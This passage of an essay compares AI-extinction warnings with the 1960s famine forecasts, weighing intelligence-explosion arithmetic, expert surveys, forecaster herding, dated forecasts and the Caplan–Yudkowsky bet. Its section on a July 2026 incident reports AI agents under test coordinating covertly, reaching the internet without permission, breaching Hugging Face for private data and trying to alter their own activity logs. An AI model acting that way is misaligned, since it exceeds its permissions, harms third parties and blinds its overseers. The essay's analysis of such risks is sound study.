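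There is now more to measure. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's report, based on its own measurements, that AI systems completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. They think AI systems may be able to automate most of this work within a few years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which would produce the next improvement sooner. They call the result an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less.

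Whether this happens depends largely on a number, *r*, that measures the returns to research. In a simple version, suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times whenever the total research done on it doubles. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the workforce. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

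| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Eleventh doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 5.7 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 4 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | about 2 weeks |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

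The argument for an intelligence explosion resembles the Paddocks' calculation because both depend on a key assumption. The Paddocks' famine date assumed that Indian harvests would not grow. An intelligence explosion requires *r* to stay above 1, and if *r* is even slightly lower than that, progress gradually slows instead of accelerating.

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training time could slow progress too, because a run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are.

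Chan and colleagues, by contrast, say all this themselves. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they list the data that would settle the main questions. They present extinction only as the most extreme of several possible results of losing control. The paper's tone is closer to that of the Academy's 1963 report than to the opening of *The Population Bomb*.

Landau-Taylor's charge that experts disguise a feeling with graphs doesn't fit a careful paper about fast AI progress well. But such a paper supports only part of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and readers may trust the rest of the argument because of it.

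### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

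People who had warned about AI for years had predicted this general kind of behavior. Hiltzik replies that humans were to blame, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would have prevented the break-in. He quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who objects to stories of agents that scheme and escape from cages, and blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions."

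Mitchell may be right about the words and the blame. But the warning was always that engineers might fail to contain systems whose behavior they had not fully foreseen, and OpenAI, a well-funded laboratory, did fail to contain one. It had every reason to be careful and still wasn't careful enough, which matters if the remedy is for people to take more care.

The incident is a long way from extinction, and recent shocks are easy to overrate. Ehrlich and others read two failed monsoons as the start of a famine, and then the rains came back. No similar reversal will make AI agents weaker next year, because companies keep training more capable ones. Better safeguards could make them safer, but the incident doesn't show how quickly engineers will improve those safeguards. It supports the warning that AI systems can get out of control, but hardly supports the claim that this would kill everyone.

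### What could put things right

The famine forecasts failed partly because people had reasons to respond to food shortages, even without a central authority that understood the whole problem. When food is scarce, prices rise and farmers plant more, and donors pay breeders to develop better seed. Parents also eventually have fewer children when more of them survive.

Several things might do the same for AI. Progress might slow by itself as the easy discoveries run out, as it has in drug development and farming. Companies also lose customers if their products misbehave. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems could speed up safety research along with everything else, and that machines might surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do in general, which would give governments time to respond.

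Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, are adequate for any threat from AI. He thinks AI should not be regulated as one technology because it is a tool with different uses in medicine, defense and commerce. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who points out that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that officials can already charge companies that release dangerous products.

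Lind's approach suits most of the harm that AI does now. But the law usually changes after people have been hurt. A court can punish a company for a harmful product, and other companies learn from the case. This works only if courts and companies survive the first disaster.

Speed is the main difficulty. The breeding program that began in Mexico in 1943 took more than twenty years to get short-stemmed wheat to Asian farms, and the breeders had that much time because the population took decades to double. If AI progress sped up tenfold, legislators would have about five weeks to do what they now do in a year.

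Remedies may also spread more slowly than threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. The Green Revolution had an advantage because its remedy, seed, also copies itself.

It is also hard to point to a remedy for the dangers of AI that is already working, whereas by 1967 Mexican wheat yields had been rising for years. Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Marcus, who thinks Hubinger's estimate of the danger is absurd, agrees that no research sponsored by people like Hubinger has produced a demonstrated solution. Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

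Skeptics can fairly reply that Ehrlich could not see a rescue either, although he knew about the new crops. Failing to imagine a solution is weak evidence that none will come. The history of the famine forecasts is therefore encouraging if AI improves gradually. But if it improves as suddenly as Chan and colleagues think possible, there may be no time for the kind of corrections that fed India.

### How far the experts agree

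Nobody seems to have polled biologists and agronomists about famine in 1968, but researchers have polled AI specialists several times. Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was about 5%. Most of the people she contacted did not answer, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond.

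The forecasting panel that Tetlock helps run gives low odds even to AI killing around a billion people. Landau-Taylor doubts that such numbers mean anything. He cites work by Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov to argue that pooling forecasts is useful for some kinds of events but uninformative about the arrival of superintelligence. If he is right, skeptics cannot use the low estimates as evidence, because they are as uninformative as the high ones.

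As with population, people who seem to agree often hold different beliefs. Many people now believe that AI will become far more capable, and even Marcus presumes that machines will eventually be superintelligent, but far fewer believe that this would probably kill everyone. Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the danger, did not co-write the September paper. According to Business Today, MIT Technology Review's contributors disagree with one another. One saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, based on what it can do today, and another was more cautious.

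People who warn about AI also differ widely on timing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, speaking for himself, said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls an overthrow by May an outlier prediction and says that most people in Christiano's circle expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

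AI experts have no consensus forecast of extinction for skeptics to discredit, which weakens the strong form of the skeptics' argument. It would also be misleading, for the same reason, to tell the public that experts expect AI to kill everyone. Many experts do think the chance is too large to ignore, which is closer to what demographers thought about population growth than to what Ehrlich thought about famine.

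Opinion outside the field has begun to shift too. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an essayist who lived through warnings of nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate disaster explains why he was skeptical about AI but says this is changing. He had asked an AI system how it might cause extinction and found some of the answers "scarily plausible." Ehrlich's scenarios showed that a frightening story is poor evidence, so the essayist's change of mind should not count for much.

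### Signs of herding among those who warn

Many of the best-known people who warn about AI are close to one another. Mother Jones calls them "a small world" and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Landau-Taylor criticized. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Scott Alexander, who defends the warnings on his blog, is one of the five people who wrote the best-known scenario of how AI might escape control.

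In each case, some of the leading figures also shared an intellectual source. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found the laboratories that now lead the field. If so, laboratory heads and their critics are not giving independent opinions when they both say that superintelligence is dangerous. Vogt's book similarly influenced both Ehrlich and Hugh Moore.

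The two warnings also look alike in their funding. Marcus estimates that people who fear extinction from AI have attracted perhaps close to a billion dollars. He doesn't show that the donors influenced anyone's conclusions, and people who already fear AI are more likely to apply for grants to study the danger. But the history of demography is a reason to ask what the donors chose not to fund.

On November 5, 2026, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic reported that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. They attributed most of the speedup to help from AI models. Within days, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote that the intelligence explosion would "be happening in 2027 after all."

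People who all respond to one new report are responding to common evidence. But Anthropic had removed the most important data before publication, saying that it could help competitors. Most readers could therefore see METR's conclusion but not the evidence for it, which is the condition under which cascades form. They had to rely heavily on four people. Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company for access. Cotra herself wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

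If Kokotajlo and Christiano both changed their views because of the report, their alarm in November adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Counting METR, Kokotajlo and Christiano as three separate warnings would then repeat the mistake of counting Coale and Hoover's simulation three times.

### Signs that they think for themselves

Reactions to METR's report varied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi agreed that superintelligence could arrive in 2027 but worried that some people were going "too far too fast" in treating this as the baseline. He also asked why anyone had needed METR's report before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. This doesn't look like a cascade, since someone in the same circle was telling the others they had misjudged how much the report added.

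Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has also made its forecast less alarming. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. People who held a belief mainly because their friends did would have had little reason to publish that change.

It is harder to argue that Hinton and Bengio were following others. Both had worked on neural networks for decades and were famous before they began to warn about extinction. They could judge for themselves whether the systems were improving faster than they had expected, although their ideas about what a superintelligence would do may well have come from people like Yudkowsky.

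Conformity may lead people at AI companies to hide their fears in public, rather than to sound more alarmed, as skeptics suppose. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. In the 1960s many demographers kept quiet about their doubts. If Coxon is right, some AI researchers are instead keeping quiet about their fears, and are more worried than their public statements suggest. However, people who work among privately fearful colleagues could easily adopt the same belief from them.

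Agreement that AI is improving quickly comes mostly from shared evidence, since thousands of people use and test the systems. The belief that a superintelligence would destroy humanity has no such evidence behind it and comes largely from arguments that a small group developed. Skeptics have better grounds to suspect that people hold this belief because others do, though that isn't true of those who checked the arguments and found them sound.

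### Forecasts with dates

Yudkowsky avoids dates, but others who warn about AI have published them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and then, in one of two endings, the world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called it their best guess. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI that matches people at most tasks, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Landau-Taylor gives those medians as 2028 to 2032.

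People who say AI 2027 predicted doom in 2027 are making the same mistake as the critics who read Ehrlich's magazine fiction as a forecast. But the year is in the title, so readers can be expected to remember it.

The group has since changed its dates more than once. It tracks the arrival of an "automated coder," meaning the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

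| When | What the group said |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes 3 to 5 years later than in its previous model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner again |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 |

Ehrlich and the AI forecasters both changed their dates. Ehrlich postponed his predicted famines without explaining what had changed his mind. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons for its revision, so readers can see how much of it rests on measurement and how much on judgment.

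METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, but newer data led him to choose 4 months. Over two years, the length would grow by a factor of about 21 (2^(24/5.5)) at the slower rate and 64 (2^(24/4)) at the faster one. This small correction to the rate roughly triples the result, and population projections are similarly sensitive to small changes in the growth rate.

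Another reason was closer to an impression. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% success. He reduced this to one year because a new model impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by

log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6.3 months

Landau-Taylor would call that a feeling presented with a graph, and he would be largely right on this point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that their own method has "huge weaknesses," since it is unclear how long a task an automated coder would need to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now also use estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers.

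### How the forecasts are turning out

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He found that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend had implied, and the gap was widening.

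Naam's explanation is that tests favor tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. This could also reconcile his finding with METR's report, which measured the speed of progress at Anthropic by well-specified tests. However, he had hardly any data from Anthropic, and a few months is a short time to judge a trend. He also says many predictions by the forecasters he criticizes have been "stunningly accurate."

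The forecasters of the 1960s looked at two bad harvests and overlooked the fields where the new wheat was growing. Naam advises looking at what AI does inside companies instead of extrapolating from a chart, and that is the right lesson from the forecasters' failure. But following his advice could weaken the skeptics' case if companies' internal figures start to rise.

Skeptics have made checkable forecasts as well. In an open letter to Steven Pinker, Alexander recalls that in 2022 Marcus pointed out that the AI models of the time could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get this right, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered it correctly.

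Pinker was wrong about this, but he may still be right about extinction. The people who dismissed Vogt in 1948 relied on a population forecast that was much too low and were still right about food. But Pinker's error does mean that neither side can claim the better record. The people who warn about AI have been more accurate about how fast it would improve, but they may have predicted too early a date for when it will do real research alone, and the most important forecast, about extinction, can't be checked yet.

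### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether AI would end the world by January 1, 2030. If it has not, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation (Caplan 2017). Simon and Ehrlich could settle their bet on metals afterwards, but Yudkowsky could not collect after human extinction, so Caplan had to pay first.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* reproduces the bet's detailed terms, which are stricter than most descriptions suggest. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth," so Caplan would win even if an AI killed eight billion people but a few villages survived. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world using an AI under their own control.

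The bet reveals much less about the two men's beliefs than it seems to. Doubling money in 13 years requires a return above inflation of

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year

Caplan says he sees this mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below that figure. If he could safely earn 2% a year elsewhere, his $100 would grow to about $129, so on average the bet beats saving as long as the chance of losing is below 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. Someone quite worried about AI could therefore have taken Caplan's side.

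Yudkowsky's side of the bet is equally uninformative, because the bet is a loan that he repays only if the world survives, and the same is true of a bank loan. If he could borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation, a bank loan was the better deal even if he was certain of doom. His terms also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

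Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a second wager on the same terms, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid Colburn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here in 2030. Colburn is in effect borrowing at 19% a year or more above inflation, a much stronger sign of pessimism than Yudkowsky's 5.5%.

Caplan adds that he has never met anyone who fears AI and says they are borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This would be a fair test of people who are certain of extinction. But someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10% would expect to repay $450 for Colburn's $250, and should refuse. The shortage of takers therefore shows that few people are both nearly certain of extinction by 2030 and willing to bet on it. Most people who warn about AI never claimed to be that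 certain.

If humanity still exists in 2030, Caplan will have gained $350 from the two bets, before inflation, although Yudkowsky never quite predicted extinction by then.

### Mass death and extinction

Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die, in a world of 3.5 billion. If he had been right, the survivors would have changed their policies and carried on. India's government responded to the droughts of the 1960s by buying seed and investing in farming. Some AI warnings are about human extinction, which would leave no one to learn from the mistake.

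This is a strong point for the people who warn, because it means they do not need Ehrlich's certainty. Counting only people now alive, a chance *p* of extinction costs as many lives on average as the certain death of 200 million when

*p* = 200 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 2.4%

Someone who thinks a well-founded forecast of Ehrlich's famine would have justified a large effort to prevent it should think the same about a well-founded estimate of a 2.4% chance of human extinction from AI.

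But extinction is also much harder to bring about. A famine forecast needs only a bad enough shortage, while a forecast of extinction needs every refuge to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, a 30% chance that this leads to mass killing, and a 20% chance that the killing leaves nobody alive. The chance of extinction is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2%

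and the chance of mass killing is 6%. Nobody knows the real figures. The example shows only that a person can reject a forecast of extinction, as the RAND researchers mostly do, and still have reason to fear a disaster as large as the one Ehrlich described.

Critics say talk of extinction draws attention away from lesser harms. Hiltzik mentions lost jobs and pollution from data centers. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that the technology is powerful put in billions more. Philip Hauser made a similar complaint in the 1960s, when he called the population explosion a smoke screen that hid slums and racism.

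Hauser's complaint was reasonable, but it was not evidence about harvests. Warnings about AI could likewise be a distraction and still be correct. If Marcus is right, however, the people warning about AI have helped to finance the technology they fear, which Ehrlich, despite his mistakes, never did.
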